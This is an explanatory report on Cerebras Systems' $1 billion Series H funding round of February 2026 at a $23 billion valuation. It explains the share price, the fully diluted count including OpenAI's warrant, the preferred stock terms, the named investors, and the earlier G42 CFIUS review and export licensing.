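# Cerebras's $1 billion funding round of February 2026 at a $23 billion valuation

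## The company, its chip and the words of a funding round

On 3 February 2026, the American chipmaker Cerebras Systems announced that it had raised $1 billion in its Series H funding round. In the announcement, Cerebras (2026) put its "post-money valuation" at about $23 billion and said the investment firm Tiger Global led the round.

Investors paid $1 billion in cash. The $23 billion valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares counted, not an amount anyone paid.

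### The company up to 2024

Cerebras, based in Sunnyvale, California, designs computer chips for artificial intelligence, builds computers around them and rents out time on those computers. Andrew Feldman, Gary Lauterbach, Michael James, Sean Lie and Jean-Philippe Fricker founded the company in 2015. They had worked together at SeaMicro, a server maker that Feldman and Lauterbach started in 2007 and sold to the chip company AMD in 2012 for $334 million. Feldman is the chief executive of Cerebras and Lie its chief technology officer.

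Most of what outsiders know about the company's finances comes from the final prospectus for its public share offering, dated 13 May 2026 (Cerebras, 2026). In a letter at the front, the founders say they bet that AI would need its own processors and that adapting an existing design would fall short, so someone would have to start from scratch. Pursuing these bets nearly put the company out of business. At one stage it was spending $8 million a month, and about $200 million went on packaging alone, which involved attaching an enormous piece of silicon to a circuit board, powering it and keeping it cool. In July 2019, Cerebras had a working product.

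Cerebras announced the chip, the Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE), the following month. A second version followed in April 2021 and a third in March 2024. Deliveries came later than the announcements (the founders date their first systems to 2020 and the second generation to 2022). The third generation is still current. *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, Cerebras' product page for its August 2026 machine, the CS-4, lists three WSE-3 Turbo chips in each system.

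Cerebras's early customers were mostly national laboratories, supercomputing centres and drug companies, and its revenue in 2022 was only $24.6 million. Interest in AI hardware grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Cerebras's revenue rose to $78.7 million in 2023 and $290.3 million in 2024, though 85% of the 2024 figure came from one customer, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42.

### One chip from a whole wafer

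Chip factories make chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. The factory prints the same circuit in a grid across the wafer, saws it into chips and throws away those that fail testing. Some always fail because every wafer has flaws, and this is a large part of why chips are small. Suppose a wafer has ten flaws scattered across it. If the factory cuts it into a hundred chips, it loses at most ten of them. If the whole wafer is one chip, that chip has all ten flaws, and the factory ordinarily has to throw it away.

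Several companies tried to build wafer-sized chips anyway in the 1970s and 1980s, and all of them failed. The best funded was probably Trilogy Systems, the computer designer Gene Amdahl's company, which raised an estimated $230 million. Amdahl eventually said that the idea would need a manufacturing yield of 99.99%, which he thought was a century away.

Cerebras designed its chip to tolerate the flaws. The chip has hundreds of thousands of small processing cores, including spares, and it shuts down faulty cores and sends data around them. Makers of memory chips had long used the same method. Cerebras also developed a way to wire together the separate circuits on the wafer during manufacturing, so that the whole grid works as one processor. The finished chip is a square about 21.5 centimetres on a side, which Cerebras says is 58 times the size of Nvidia's B200 chip.

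Cerebras makes its chips very large to speed up data movement. Signals travel far faster within a chip than between chips, and a large chip has room for a lot of on-chip memory (SRAM), which is fast but bulky. These advantages matter most for the work that Cerebras now mainly sells.

### What Cerebras sells

Cerebras machines can do both training and inference, the two kinds of AI computing. Training makes a model by adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. It writes an answer one token at a time, each depending on the ones before, so engineers measure inference speed in tokens per second. Cerebras has centred its sales pitch on fast inference since it opened an inference service in August 2024.

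Cerebras earns money in two ways. One is selling machines to customers who want the hardware on their own premises, often to control their data. The standard machine at the time of the Series H round was the CS-3, a computer built around a single third-generation chip. Cerebras books this revenue when the customer takes control of the machine, usually on shipment or delivery. Hardware brought in $358.4 million in 2025, or 70% of the company's $510.0 million revenue.

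Cerebras also rents out computing. Some cloud customers reserve a fixed amount for a fixed term and pay whether they use it or not, an arrangement known as "take-or-pay". Others pay by the token. Rentals, together with support and services for machines already sold, made up the remaining $151.6 million. Renting spreads revenue over the life of the contract, but Cerebras has to build the machines and find data centres for them before the customer owes much. It therefore needs capital up front, which the $1 billion can help provide. Its spending on property and equipment rose from $23.4 million in 2024 to $382.7 million in 2025.

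Long contracts also create a backlog, which is work that customers have signed for and the company has yet to deliver. It appears in the accounts as "remaining performance obligations". At the end of 2025 Cerebras reported a backlog of $24.6 billion, about 48 times that year's revenue, with much of it due from OpenAI. Backlog is less certain than revenue because the company still has to build and deliver what it has promised. Cerebras expected to recognise only about 15% of the total as revenue by the end of 2027.

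### How a round sets a valuation

Shares in a private company have no daily price, because they do not trade on an exchange. A price appears when the company sells some. Take an invented company with 90 shares, which sells 10 new ones to an investor at $1 each. Convention then applies the investor's $1 to every share there is:

- Post-money valuation = price per share × all shares, including the new ones = $1 × 100 = $100.
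- Pre-money valuation = post-money valuation − new money = $100 − $10 = $90.
- Part of the company sold = new money ÷ post-money valuation = $10 ÷ $100 = 10%.

The old owners' stake has fallen from 100% of the company to 90%, which is called dilution. On paper they have lost nothing, since their 90 shares at $1 each are worth $90, the same as the pre-money valuation, and the company has $10 more in the bank.

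So a $10 purchase has valued the company at $100. Each share carries the same claim on the business, so the $1 just paid for one is the best available guess at the value of the rest. But the holders of the other 90 shares took no part in the sale. Some of them might have accepted 80 cents a share, and others might have refused $2. The valuation also depends heavily on the negotiated share price. If the investor had paid $2 each for 5 shares, the company would have received the same $10, but its post-money valuation would have been 95 × $2, or $190.

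The market value of a listed company is calculated by the same multiplication, but its share price changes throughout the trading day as investors buy and sell, and sceptics can bet against it. An investor who thinks a private company is overpriced can usually only stay out of the round, so the price reflects the views of those who take part. In the Series H round, the new money was a little over 4% of the post-money valuation, and the price paid for those new shares was used to value the rest of the company.

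### Which shares count

Unlike the invented company with its 100 shares, a real company has also promised shares that do not exist yet. Employees hold options, which are rights to buy shares at a price fixed when the company granted them, and stock awards, which turn into shares after some years of service and sometimes only after a stock market listing. Outside parties may hold warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, often on conditions. In December 2025 Cerebras gave two customers, G42 and OpenAI, warrants to buy shares at one cent or less each, so the shares are nearly free if the customers meet the conditions.

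The fully diluted share count includes all of these as if they were already shares. According to Cerebras's figures for the end of 2025, it had issued 171.2 million shares of all classes, and its options, awards and warrants could create another 78.9 million, or 46 for every 100 issued. At the same share price, a valuation based on the fully diluted count is therefore much higher than one based on issued shares, though both are valid. The fully diluted count gives a new investor a more cautious estimate of what fraction of the company the money buys. However, it includes some shares that may never be issued, because OpenAI receives its full allotment only if it buys far more computing than it has committed to.

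### Why a preferred share is worth more

The multiplication treats all shares alike. But investors in private rounds normally buy preferred stock, which has rights that the ordinary shares of founders and employees lack. The most important is the liquidation preference. If someone buys Cerebras or the company winds up, preferred holders receive either their original purchase price plus any declared but unpaid dividends, or what they would have received by converting to ordinary stock, whichever is greater. This applied to every series outstanding at the end of 2025. Preferred holders also have priority for any dividends, though Cerebras has never declared one.

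If the invented investor has the same right, the payout depends on the price at which the company is sold. At $200, the investor converts, and every share receives $2. At $50, conversion would bring only $5, so the investor takes back the original $10 and leaves $40 for the 90 ordinary shares, about 44 cents each. At $10, the investor gets everything. The preferred shares never receive less than the ordinary ones and receive more when the sale price is low, so they must be worth more. If $1 is a fair price for a preferred share, an ordinary share is worth less than $1, and the whole company is worth less than its $100 post-money valuation.

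Cerebras's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much less its ordinary stock was worth than its preferred stock. The company valued ordinary stock at $82.02 a share in December 2025, when it priced the two warrants. From January it sold Series H preferred stock at $89.0156 a share, so the ordinary stock was valued about 8% lower.

Some of that gap has other causes. The board had no market price, so it relied on outside appraisers, whose method Cerebras describes on pages 110 and 111 of the prospectus. The appraisers first estimated the value of the whole business from forecast cash flows and the prices of similar listed companies. They divided this value among the classes of stock by weighing possible outcomes, including a listing. Then they applied a discount because ordinary shares in a private company are hard to sell. Preferred shares are hard to sell too, so the discount is little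 evidence of what the rights are worth. The two figures are also some weeks apart.

An approaching listing should narrow the gap in value between preferred and ordinary shares, because under Cerebras's terms a public offering that raises at least $500 million converts each preferred share into one ordinary share, which ends the preference. The company's accounts are loosely consistent with this. At the end of 2024, when no listing was close, the company's estimated value for a preferred share was $30.56, and the reported value of employees' options implies about $27.04 for an ordinary share, a gap of 11% to 12%. For Series H, the difference between the classes is therefore a reason to reduce the $23 billion valuation by several per cent, but it could not account for a large error.

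### The rounds before September 2025

Start-ups name their funding rounds by letter, in alphabetical order. Cerebras lists the number of shares in each series and their total purchase price in the notes to its accounts, from page F-26. Dividing the total price by the number of shares gives the price per share. The valuations are those that the company or the press gave at the time.

| Round | Date | Amount | Price per share | Valuation |
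|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | May 2016 | $27.0 million | $0.85 | not known |
| Series B | December 2016 | $25.0 million | $2.75 | not known |
| Series C | January 2017 | $65.0 million | $8.95 | not known |
| Series D | November 2018 | $79.8 million | $16.15 | over $1 billion |
| Series E | November 2019 | $272.1 million | $18.24 | $2.4 billion |
| Series F | November 2021 | $254.4 million | $27.74 | over $4 billion |
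| Series F-1 | July to September 2024 | $85.0 million | $14.66 | not known |

The seven rounds raised $808 million in total. Press reports put Series D at $88 million, somewhat above the figure in the accounts. Benchmark, Foundation Capital and Eclipse, the venture capital firms that led Series A, paid 85 cents a share, and the price had risen about 33-fold by Series F.

The Series F-1 price of $14.66 a share was little more than half the Series F price, set less than three years earlier. At that price, the 136.3 million shares in issue at the end of 2024 come to $2.0 billion, or $2.6 billion including options and stock awards. On either count, the company seems to have lost a large part of its 2021 value during the biggest boom its industry had known.

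Cerebras had probably not lost value. It calls the $14.66 price of its Series F-1 shares a discounted one, fixed in an agreement of May 2024. When the investment firm Alpha Wave bought $45 million of the shares that September, the company's own estimate of their value was $27.02 each, close to the Series F price. Multiplying the F-1 price by the share count would therefore have given a valuation just over half of what Cerebras thought right. Most of the shares on offer were meant for G42, the company's largest customer, which in the end bought none.

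## The February 2026 round: price, buyers and terms

News of the round broke on 13 January 2026, when Bloomberg's *Cerebras in Discussions to Raise Funds at $22 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the company was in talks to raise roughly $1 billion at a valuation of $22 billion before the new money. Bloomberg's only source, an unnamed person familiar with the matter, said Cerebras still planned to list its shares. Cerebras had signed its computing contract with OpenAI three weeks earlier, on 24 December.

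The round closed at about the price in that report. Cerebras signed a purchase agreement with the investors in January and sold them the shares in several closings, the last in February. The first closing was probably around 28 January, the date of a new investors' rights agreement that Cerebras (2026) lists in an amended registration statement of 11 May. Most of the money seems to have arrived in January, because Cerebras counts $1.0 billion of Series H proceeds in the cash it received that month (page 106 of the prospectus). The announcement is dated 3 February, but the company posted it on the 4th, the date that press reports use.

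The $22 billion valuation discussed in the talks plus the $1 billion raised equals $23 billion, so the valuation did not change between the talks and the closing. The OpenAI contract was already in place when the investors agreed to that valuation.

### The price of one share

The announcement gave the valuation and the amount raised but no price per share. Cerebras supplied that in the prospectus, on page 171. It sold 11,394,059 shares of Series H preferred stock at $89.0156 each:

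- Money raised = 11,394,059 × $89.0156 = $1,014 million.
- Shares counted in the valuation = $23 billion ÷ $89.0156 = about 258.4 million.
- Part of the company sold = 11.4 million ÷ 258.4 million = about 4.4%.

The same calculation can be done for the previous round, Series G, in which Cerebras raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $8.1 billion (Renaissance Capital, 2025).

| | Series G (September–October 2025) | Series H (January–February 2026) | Series H ÷ Series G |
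|---|---|---|---|
| Shares sold | 30.4 million | 11.4 million | 0.38 |
| Price per share | $36.2324 | $89.0156 | 2.46 |
| Money raised | $1,100 million | $1,014 million | 0.92 |
| Post-money valuation | $8.1 billion | $23 billion | 2.84 |
| Shares implied by the valuation | 223.6 million | 258.4 million | 1.16 |
| Part of the company sold | 13.6% | 4.4% | 0.32 |

Cerebras raised almost as much as it had four months before and gave up about a third as much of the company for it.

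Press reports said the valuation had nearly tripled, but the share price rose less, to 2.46 times its Series G level, because the company's value was spread over more shares. Fidelity, the fund manager, bought $700 million of Series G. Those shares were worth $1.72 billion at the Series H price. They would have been worth $1.99 billion if they had risen as much as the valuation.

### Where the extra shares came from

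The two valuations imply that the share count grew by about 35 million in four months. Series H investors paid for only 11.4 million of those shares. The other 23 million or so brought in almost no money. Their most likely source is the warrant that Cerebras gave OpenAI in December, which covers up to 33.4 million shares.

Cerebras did not publish the share count behind its $23 billion valuation, but the idea can be tested with its figures for the end of 2025. The table starts with the shares that existed then, adds the promised shares in turn, and values each total at the Series H price.

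| Shares counted | Number | Value at $89.0156 |
|---|---|---|
| Issued at the end of 2025, plus Series H | 182.6 million | $16.3 billion |
| Plus employees' options and stock awards | 226.2 million | $20.1 billion |
| Plus G42's warrant | 228.0 million | $20.3 billion |
| Plus OpenAI's warrant in full | 261.5 million | $23.3 billion |

Only the last row gives a valuation that rounds to $23 billion. The share count would have to include about 30 million of OpenAI's 33.4 million shares to reach exactly $23.0 billion.

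Companies often count shares set aside for staff but not yet awarded, and the Series G valuation may have included some. The 223.6 million shares in that valuation are nearly 7 million more than the issued shares, options and stock awards at the end of 2025, even after adding back the shares that Cerebras bought from employees in the meantime. If the Series H count included a similar reserve, it could also have included about 24 million of the shares covered by OpenAI's warrant. Unless the reserve had grown very large, the $23 billion valuation includes most of the warrant, which accounts for between $2.1 billion and $2.7 billion of the total.

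OpenAI may never earn all the shares in its warrant. If it earns them all, Cerebras will have a far bigger contract than the one it signed in December, and each share ought to be worth more. Counting the whole warrant while valuing the business on the smaller contract would therefore understate the share price the business could support.

The $23 billion valuation is not directly comparable with the market value of a listed chipmaker, which usually counts only issued shares. Counting only issued shares, Cerebras was worth about $16.3 billion at the Series H price, and the new investors bought 6.2% of the company.

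Employees' options distort the valuation much less. It counts each option as a full share, although the holder has to pay an average of $4.97 to turn it into one. If employees exercised all 28.4 million options, Cerebras would receive about $141 million, well under 1% of the valuation.

### The price against sales

Investors valued Cerebras at about 45 times its 2025 revenue of $510.0 million. The company had an operating loss that year, so the more common comparison with profits is not possible.

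The multiple is a little lower if it excludes cash or uses the latest quarter's sales. Cerebras ended 2025 with $1.34 billion of cash and securities, and Series H added $1.0 billion. Without that money, investors were valuing the business at about $20.7 billion, or 41 times revenue. (The $1.0 billion that OpenAI lent Cerebras in January doesn't change this figure, because the debt offsets the cash.) Sales were also growing quickly. Revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was $171.4 million, or $686 million a year at that rate, which puts the full $23 billion at 34 times sales.

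Cerebras's valuation rose much faster than its revenue after Series G. Revenue was $420.1 million in the twelve months to September 2025, so the $8.1 billion Series G valuation was about 19 times sales. Revenue for the twelve months to December was 21% higher, at $510.0 million, but the valuation rose 184%, to $23 billion. At the same multiple as in Series G, Cerebras would have been worth a little under $10 billion in January.

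Sales growth accounts for only a small part of the increase in valuation. Investors may have become keener on AI chips in general over those four months, but the biggest known change at Cerebras was the OpenAI contract. The price depended mainly on revenue that Cerebras had yet to earn, and its $24.6 billion backlog was slightly larger than the new valuation.

### Who bought

Cerebras announced that Tiger Global led the round and that other investors included Benchmark, Fidelity, Atreides Management, Alpha Wave Global, Altimeter, AMD, Coatue and 1789 Capital. Many of the named investors had also taken part in Series G, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras raises $1B more for its wafer-size AI chip* (2026).

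The purchase amounts are public for only three of the buyers. A company going public in the US must disclose its dealings with large shareholders, so the prospectus lists purchases by holders of more than 5% of the stock.

| Investor | Bought in Series G | Bought in Series H | Part of Series H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | $25 million | $225 million | 22.2% |
| Fidelity | $700 million | $100 million | 9.9% |
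| Alpha Wave | $45 million | $100 million | 9.9% |
| All others | $330 million | $589 million | 58.1% |

Tiger Global, a New York firm that invests in private and listed technology companies, is among the investors in the last row, and the amount it invested is not public. A lead investor like Tiger Global normally negotiates the price and terms that the others accept, and often buys the most. The largest known purchase in this round is Benchmark's $225 million, but Tiger Global could have spent more than that or much less.

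Several of the other buyers, including Fidelity, Coatue and Altimeter, also own large amounts of listed stock. Such firms often buy into a company shortly before it lists, and SiliconANGLE reported that Cerebras hoped to go public as early as the second quarter of 2026. They were probably comparing the $89 price with what stock market investors might pay within months.

All three shareholders in the table bought more of the round than they needed to keep their stakes level. Before the round, Benchmark held about 6% of the fully diluted shares, Fidelity about 8% and Alpha Wave a little over 4%. To avoid dilution by the new shares, each needed to buy the same percentage of the round. Benchmark bought more than three times that much, and Alpha Wave more than twice.

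Others who knew the company well did not buy. Eclipse and Foundation Capital, both investors since Series A, still owned more than 5% each and had partners on the board, but neither appears in the table of Series H purchases. Cerebras also states that none of its directors or executive officers bought shares in the round. The price may not have been the reason. A venture fund that has already spent its money cannot easily buy more, and both firms already had large stakes in Cerebras.

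A purchase by an existing owner is mixed evidence about the price. Benchmark knew the business well because its partner Eric Vishria sat on the board. But it also owned 15.1 million older shares, and the new price raised their paper value from $546 million to $1.34 billion, a gain it could show its own investors. However, Benchmark also paid $225 million in cash in the round, so it had a strong reason to want a low price.

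### Benchmark's two special funds

Benchmark could not comfortably have made this $225 million purchase from its ordinary funds. The firm deliberately keeps each one below $450 million, according to techclutchy's *Benchmark raises $225M in special funds to double down on Cerebras* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch report, so the purchase would have taken at least half of one. Venture funds spread their money over many startups because most return little, and their investors usually limit how much can go into any one company.

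Benchmark raised money for two new partnerships. Cerebras names them in a note on page 177 of its prospectus as Benchmark AI Infrastructure Fund and Benchmark AI Infrastructure Fund B. Together they held 2,527,646 shares, exactly the number that Benchmark bought in Series H. The firm's older shares stayed in two of its ordinary funds.

Benchmark told Bloomberg that it had put $268 million into Cerebras over all rounds (*Benchmark, Eclipse Reap Billions in Returns From Cerebras IPO*, 2026). About 84% of that went into the February 2026 Series H round but bought only 14% of Benchmark's shares in the company, because the price per share was roughly 105 times what the firm had paid in 2016. Its partners had to persuade people to commit new money to a single company at that price, which is better evidence of confidence than a small purchase to avoid dilution.

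By June 2026, Benchmark had raised its first growth fund, meant for five or six large investments, and a person familiar with its strategy said the result at Cerebras prompted the decision, according to The Next Web's *Benchmark breaks its own rule with a $2bn raise*.

### AMD and 1789 Capital

AMD, which bought the founders' previous company, is an unusual shareholder because it competes with Cerebras. AMD makes graphics processors for AI and is Nvidia's best-known rival in that market. If customers move some of their inference work from graphics processors to wafer-sized chips, AMD may lose sales but gain on its Cerebras shares.

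A chipmaker can have other motives too, such as staying close to a possible partner or keeping a competitor from acquiring it. Cerebras had declined an approach from Nvidia about a possible acquisition, according to The Manila Times' *Nvidia rival Cerebras Systems valued at $23.1 billion in latest financing* (2026). With such motives, AMD might accept a price that a purely financial investor would refuse. Its participation is better evidence that the technology interested a competitor than that $89 was a fair price.

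1789 Capital attracted attention for political reasons. The Manila Times described the firm as backed by Donald Trump Jr., the US president's eldest son. Cerebras has more at stake in Washington than most start-ups because much of its 2025 revenue came from Abu Dhabi, and American companies need government licences to export advanced AI chips there. A government review of foreign investment had also delayed G42's attempt to buy Cerebras shares in 2024 and early 2025.

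A link to the president's family could look valuable or like a conflict of interest, but there is no public evidence that it affected any decision about Cerebras. G42's review ended in March 2025, ten months before this round. The size of 1789's purchase is not public. In May 2026, the only investors with partners on the Cerebras board were Benchmark, Eclipse and Foundation Capital.

### The rights attached to the shares

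Cerebras sets out one group of rights for its preferred stock in the notes to its accounts (page F-27). Holders can convert a preferred share into an ordinary one at any time. They vote alongside ordinary shareholders, with one vote for each ordinary share they would get by converting, and they have the liquidation preference.

These terms gave Series H investors strong protection against a sale at a low price. They could claim $1.01 billion before ordinary shareholders received anything, and the older series could claim another $1.91 billion, for a total of $2.92 billion. If all the series rank equally, a sale of Cerebras that left $2.92 billion after debts, about an eighth of the $23 billion valuation, would have returned the Series H money in full.

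The investors had much less protection against a disappointing stock market listing, which was the more likely outcome. A large public offering would end the preference, whatever the share price. Some late private rounds include a clause called a ratchet, which gives investors extra shares if the company lists below the price they paid. A ratchet can inflate a valuation, because investors will agree to a higher price if they will be compensated when it proves too high. The accounts describe no such clause at Cerebras. The one-for-one conversion rate changes only for events such as share splits and stock dividends. As far as these terms go, investors who paid $89 a share risked a loss if the company listed below that price.

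One buyer, the landlord of a data centre in Canada, paid the same price without getting the preference. It bought 168,509 non-voting ordinary shares at $89.0156 each, for $15.0 million. (The notes to the accounts date the agreement to March 2026, but the list of share sales in the registration statement dates the sale to January.) The landlord was also agreeing a ten-year lease under which Cerebras expects to pay at least about $2.2 billion, so a few dollars more or less per share hardly mattered. The purchase is therefore only weak evidence of what an ordinary share was worth, or that the preference was worth nothing.

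### What the money was for

The announcement gave no purpose for the $1 billion. In the accounts (page F-40), Cerebras says it intended to use the money for "working capital and general corporate purposes", a standard phrase that covers almost any spending.

Much of the money would probably go towards Cerebras's other commitments. Before it took on the Canadian data centre, the company had already signed leases for others, with payments of about $344 million over their terms. OpenAI also lent it $1.0 billion in the same month to speed up engineering, manufacturing and data centre expansion. Together, the funding round and the loan came to about one and a half times the cash and securities Cerebras had at the end of 2025. The round was large compared with the company's past sales but modest compared with the cost of delivering what it had promised.

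### The December buyback at $36

Weeks before investors paid $89 a share, Cerebras bought shares from its employees for less than half that price. It launched the offer in October 2025 at $36.2324 a share, the Series G price, and was prepared to spend up to $100 million. Such offers let employees of a private company sell some of their shares without waiting for it to go public.

When the offer ended in December, employees had sold 2,156,765 shares for $78.1 million, a little under four-fifths of the maximum. Most of these were options that employees gave up. Cerebras paid $70.7 million in cash, after subtracting what employees would have paid to exercise the options. The sellers included the chief financial officer, Robert Komin, and the chief operating officer, Dhiraj Mallick, who each sold 27,599 shares for about $1.0 million.

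At the Series H price, the same shares would have been worth $192 million. The employees who sold missed out on about $114 million on paper, and the benefit went to everyone who kept their shares.

Cerebras reports both prices in the prospectus without commenting on the gap between them, but its accounts may help explain it. To let some employees take part in the offer, the company dropped a condition on 185,387 stock awards, which then vested on 2 December. It recorded a cost of $6.7 million, or about $36 a share. On 24 December it issued the OpenAI warrant and valued the same kind of ordinary stock at $82.02. The company's valuation of a share had therefore more than doubled during the autumn, and the higher figure has the same date as the OpenAI contract.

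This makes the buyback less strange. Cerebras fixed the price in October, before it had signed with OpenAI and soon after outside investors had paid the same amount. But a contract of that size takes a long time to negotiate, so talks were probably under way while the offer was open. Senior managers would have known more about them than most of the employees deciding whether to sell. Two executives also sold, which suggests that they did not regard a much higher price as certain, though their sales were tiny compared with what they kept. Mallick alone still had options on more than a million shares.

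The $82.02 probably reflects the Series H price in part and, if so, cannot independently confirm it. The figure also appears in the table of executives' share awards on page 160, where, according to a footnote, the board "determined" it to be the fair market value at the end of 2025. The board considers, among other things, the price at which the company has sold preferred stock to investors. Cerebras finished preparing these accounts on 31 March 2026, two months after it had begun selling shares at $89.0156, so the board probably knew what investors were offering when it settled on $82.02.

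## Gulf customers, the withdrawn listing and the September 2025 round

Cerebras had been trying to list its shares for more than a year when it began selling Series G shares in September 2025. On 31 July 2024, Cerebras (2024) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before offering shares to the public. It announced the public version on 30 September (Cerebras, 2024), but had not yet decided the number of shares or the price range. That offering never took place. Most of the company's sales went to one customer in Abu Dhabi, which was also trying to become one of its largest shareholders, and the US government was reviewing the share purchase.

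### G42 as customer and would-be owner

G42, a Cerebras customer, has businesses in energy, finance, cloud computing, security and healthcare. In 2023 the two companies began building a series of supercomputers called Condor Galaxy, used for regional AI projects such as the Arabic language model Jais, according to Sacra's *Cerebras Revenue Concentrated in G42*. G42 provided 83% of Cerebras's revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO, shows rapid revenue growth and declining losses* (2024). Its 2023 share was about $65 million. All other customers together spent about $13 million that year, less than Cerebras's total sales in 2022.

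In May 2024, G42 committed to buying $1.43 billion of Cerebras products by March 2025, about 18 times Cerebras's total sales in 2023. It also agreed to buy 22,851,296 Cerebras shares for $335 million, at a discounted $14.66 each. If G42 bought between $500 million and $5 billion of additional products and services, it would have the option to buy more shares at 17.5% below their market value.

GovCon Wire's *Report Cerebras Likely to Delay Plans of Going Public* (2024) put the resulting stake at more than 5%, but the new shares would have made up about 14% of the company when added to the 136.3 million in issue at the end of 2024, not counting the shares G42 already owned. Even Fidelity, the largest holder in the May 2026 prospectus, had only 20.4 million shares.

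Gulf customers were also financing the company by paying in advance. Cerebras names G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, as sources of its prepayments. It records such payments as customer deposits until it receives purchase orders and delivers the goods. In 2024 these deposits grew by $640.3 million, more than seven times the $85.0 million Cerebras raised by selling shares that year. As a result, its operations brought in $452.0 million of cash despite an operating loss of $101.4 million. The prepayments gave Cerebras enough cash to wait for a listing.

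### What the American review examined

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments, led by the Treasury, that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. It can let a deal through, attach conditions or refer it to the president, who can block it. The committee first has to establish that a deal falls within its powers. Mayer Brown's *Navigating Complexities for Tech General Counsels Understanding CFIUS* (2024), a set of slides from a law firm, lists the kinds of deal that do. Apart from purchases of property near sensitive sites, they are:

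- Purchases that could give a foreign buyer control of an American business.
- Smaller investments in a company that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS can review these if the buyer gains a board or observer seat, access to important technical information that is not public, or a part in major decisions beyond voting its shares.

Cerebras makes chips that need export licences, so it very probably counted as a critical technology business. In July 2024, Cerebras and G42 filed a joint notice asking CFIUS to approve G42's share purchase. In September they changed the terms so that G42 would buy Series F-2, a new class of non-voting preferred stock with otherwise the same rights as Series F-1. They argued that a purchase of non-voting shares needed no review and asked to withdraw the notice, according to AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo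 over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025).

Giving up voting rights makes it harder for an investor to control a company, but CFIUS's authority to review a smaller investment also depends on the investor's access to technical information and its influence outside of voting. G42 was building supercomputers with Cerebras, and a customer that provides more than 80% of a company's revenue can influence its decisions without owning any shares. CFIUS does not publish its reasoning, so it is unclear how much these ties mattered.

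The known worry was G42's connection to China. G42 had close ties with the Chinese technology company Huawei until Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it, according to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025). To get the investment cleared, G42 had to cut ties with Huawei and sign a security agreement with the US government. Some American lawmakers remained concerned. If they were right, a large stake in Cerebras might have helped China get advanced chip technology that US export rules were meant to keep from it.

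The review took much longer than Cerebras expected. In October 2024, sources told the press that the company expected approval by the end of the year. By the following March, Cerebras executives were waiting for the new Trump administration to fill key posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems faces delays in IPO as CFIUS review remains unresolved* (2025). The company planned to list its shares only after the review closed.

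### How the case ended

Cerebras and G42 made two concessions in early 2025, which Cerebras describes on pages F-28 and F-29 of the prospectus. They agreed in principle to remove G42 from the existing share agreement and write a new one for non-voting stock if G42 still wanted to buy. They also agreed to drop the price and volume commitments from their May 2024 supply agreement. On that basis, CFIUS let them withdraw the notice on 27 March 2025.

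The second concession, which did not involve votes, suggests that the committee was also concerned about the commercial ties between the two companies.

Four days later, Cerebras said it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). NBC Miami reported that Cerebras had obtained clearance to sell shares to G42. That was misleading, because CFIUS had agreed to the withdrawal of the notice, and the sale never happened. Either side could cancel the share agreement if G42 had not bought the shares by 15 April, only 19 days after the withdrawal. In the third quarter of 2025, Cerebras formally removed G42 from the agreement and ended its option to buy more shares. The supply agreement also ended.

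G42 passed up shares that Cerebras had valued, at the end of 2024, at more than twice what G42 would have paid. The $335 million purchase would have been worth $828 million at the Series G price, five months after the deadline. Cerebras does not explain why G42 let the deal lapse. The two sides had little time to write a new contract, and the purchase may have become less attractive without the commercial terms.

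G42's product purchases also fell well short of the $1.43 billion commitment. Cerebras recorded about $369 million of revenue from G42 in 2024 and 2025 combined, or $685 million including everything the university bought in 2025.

G42 later received more shares for almost nothing. In January 2026 it exercised a warrant from the previous month, paying less than $19,000 for 1,857,516 non-voting shares. Cerebras valued the warrant at $152.4 million and will deduct that amount from revenue as it makes the related sales, possibly until October 2031. The shares are in effect a discount on those sales. In April 2026 Cerebras gave G42 a second warrant on the same terms, for another 1,655,975 shares, and G42 exercised it that month. The shares from both warrants amount to less than 2% of the company.

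Another Abu Dhabi firm, the investment manager Lunate, has a role in a larger holding through the fund Alpha Wave Ventures II, which owned 8.1 million Cerebras shares, about 4% of the company, in March 2026. A joint venture between Lunate and the New York firm Alpha Wave Global manages the fund as its general partner. The fund made Alpha Wave's Series F-1 purchase in September 2024, while G42's was still under review.

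### Licences to ship to the Emirates

After the CFIUS case ended, Cerebras's ability to ship machines to Abu Dhabi still depended on the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Department of Commerce agency that licenses exports of advanced chips. In October 2023, the bureau had announced updated licensing requirements for many countries, including the United Arab Emirates.

Cerebras has licences to export its CS-2, CS-3 and future CS-4 machines to G42 and the university in the Emirates (page 57 of the prospectus). The licences require the company and its customers to meet strict security conditions to stop anyone diverting or misusing the technology. The government can revoke a licence if they don't meet these conditions, even after Cerebras has built the machines. The rules also change often. In January 2025, the bureau published worldwide controls on AI chips, but it later said it would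 not enforce them and planned to replace them.

Exports seem to have become much more important to Cerebras in 2025. The company reports sales by the customer's billing address, and $282.7 million of its $290.3 million revenue in 2024 went to addresses in the United States, so most of G42's purchases must have been billed there. In 2025, customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa accounted for $322.2 million, slightly more than the university spent. The change is consistent with G42 using computers in America and the university having its own shipped to Abu Dhabi, though a billing address does not prove where a machine is.

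Using machines in America might not avoid the problem permanently. Cerebras is watching a proposed law, the Remote Access Security Act, that could restrict who uses its computers from abroad.

### The September 2025 round

After G42's purchase fell through, Cerebras turned to financial investors. They bought 30,359,557 Series G shares at $36.2324 each, in several closings through October. Fidelity invested $700 million, 64% of the round.

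Fidelity seems to have been a new investor. In March 2026, forty of its funds and accounts, including the large mutual funds Contrafund and Growth Company Fund, together held exactly the number of shares that Fidelity had bought in Series G and Series H. Most of the money in the round thus came from a buyer with no older stake to revalue, which makes the price better evidence of what Cerebras was worth than a price set mainly by existing shareholders would be.

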